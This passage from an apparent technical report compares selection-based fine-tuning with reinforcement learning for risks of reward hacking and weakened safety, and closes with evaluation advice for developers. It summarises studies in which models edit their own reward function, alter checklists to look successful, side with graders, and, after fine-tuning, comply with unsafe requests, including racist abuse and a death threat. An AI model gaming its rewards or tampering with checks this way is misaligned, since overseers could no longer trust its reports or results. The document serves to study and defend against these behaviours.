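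In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues used expert iteration, as well as PPO, to train models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. According to *Honesty to Subterfuge*, such models can go on to edit their own reward function or alter a checklist to look more successful. *Honesty to Subterfuge* got similar behaviour from GPT-4o and other OpenAI models without this training, by letting them reflect on their attempts and try again. It also used high-scoring answers found this way for expert iteration, and reports that this may make GPT-4o-mini more likely to learn to game its tasks than standard expert iteration does. This is a warning for developers who repair failed answers instead of drawing new ones, because a model that keeps revising until it passes may find a loophole it would rarely find in one attempt.

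Other experiments show that both kinds of training can encourage hacking, but they use different models and tasks:

- In *Steering RL Training*, a model trained with GRPO found a loophole in its coding environment within about 80 to 100 steps.
- OpenAI tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of its o3 model. It taught copies of each checkpoint that the grader preferred one style of answer and some other authority, such as the law, preferred the opposite. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more.
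- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly under reinforcement learning unless asked to look for hacks. Supervised fine-tuning on some exploits made GPT-OSS models much readier to use others.
- Anthropic found that supervised training on documents about reward hacking changed how often a model hacked, mostly within the first 64 steps. Those steps covered about 59 million tokens, more than thirty times as many as the training file in the worked budget.

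Defenders of selection can argue that it is easier to oversee. The developer has a complete file to read, which helps with hacks that a reader can recognise, and can stop after any round to test the model. The model also changes in fewer, larger stages because selection uses fewer rounds of new samples. This gives it fewer chances to find and spread a new trick, though the advantage shrinks as developers add rounds to catch up with reinforcement learning. Fewer rounds does not always mean fewer updates, and Chaudhry's selection runs made far more updates than GRPO on two of the three problem sets.

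In *Steering RL Training*, penalising answers that a monitor flagged as reward hacks worked better than screening them out of training. Selection can only screen them out, unless the provider offers DPO.

A few rounds of selection with careful reading of the samples probably carry less risk of reward hacking than a long reinforcement learning run with the same flawed reward. But no experiment here compares the two methods from the same starting model at the same level of performance, so none shows that selection is safer for a given result.

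### Weaker refusals and less consistent tests

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's safety behaviour even when nobody is optimising a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two public collections of harmless instructions and answers, then measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models and both collections. The paper also cites earlier work in which training on correct answers to the GSM8K maths problems weakened the safety of a Llama 2 chat model.

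In a second test, they trained Llama on its own answers to the same instructions, and the damage was far smaller. With one of the two collections, the model became slightly safer after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe than the original after more passes. They conclude that new content causes most of the harm, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. This favours rejection-sampling fine-tuning over training on answers from humans or another model. But they tested self-training on only one small model and without reward selection, which could itself cause harm.

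Fine-tuning also made the measurements less consistent. Five Llama models, trained on identical data with different random seeds, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests after four passes. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning. Given the same request to insult Asian students, one tuned model criticised the user in one sample and wrote racist abuse in another. A developer who trains one model and tests it once could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

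The results differed for GPT-4o-mini, which Fraser and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service. On average, the tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original, although the results varied widely between runs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training, and the job's log showed a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the model became available. But when the tuned models did comply, some of their output was more toxic than anything the original wrote, including a threat to kill someone for voting, which could not have been detected by counting refusals alone.

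### Checks that need only samples

A developer can start by testing the teacher, the model that writes the samples. If a trait is invisible in the samples, the teacher's behaviour is the best place to look for it. It is easy to catch a teacher that loves owls by asking it about animals, or one that cheats at chess by letting it play. The developer should test the teacher with the system prompt it will have during sampling. If the student won't have it, it is safest to keep anything the student shouldn't learn out of the prompt.

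Before training, it makes sense to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to drop samples with reasoning about whether to cheat, even if the final answer is honest. Asking a strong language model to read the training file and predict its side effects takes little effort, and in the comparison by Ye and colleagues it worked better than asking researchers.

After training, the most informative comparison is with a control like the one Lambert suggests, a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers. Those answers should come from the original model without any special prompt, and both models should be tested on questions unrelated to the task. If only the model trained on selected samples has changed, the selection or the sampling prompt caused the change. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 to $38 for each GPT-4o-mini run on about 14,600 examples, so a control is often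 affordable. Training each version several times with different seeds is better still.

The questions should include some that tempt the model to misbehave. Coding problems with one wrong test work well, because a program can check whether the solution special-cases that test. A developer needs many samples to detect small changes, such as about 430 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hacking from 5% to 10%. It also helps to repeat the questions with the system prompt from training, with the one customers will use, and with no system prompt, since a trait may appear in only one of these cases.

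For refusals, Fraser and colleagues recommend testing repeatedly at every sampling setting users can choose, and grading how harmful the answers are instead of only counting refusals. Developers using a hosted service should read its rules before testing. During the GPT-4o-mini tests, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety benchmark, and the researchers had to leave those questions out.
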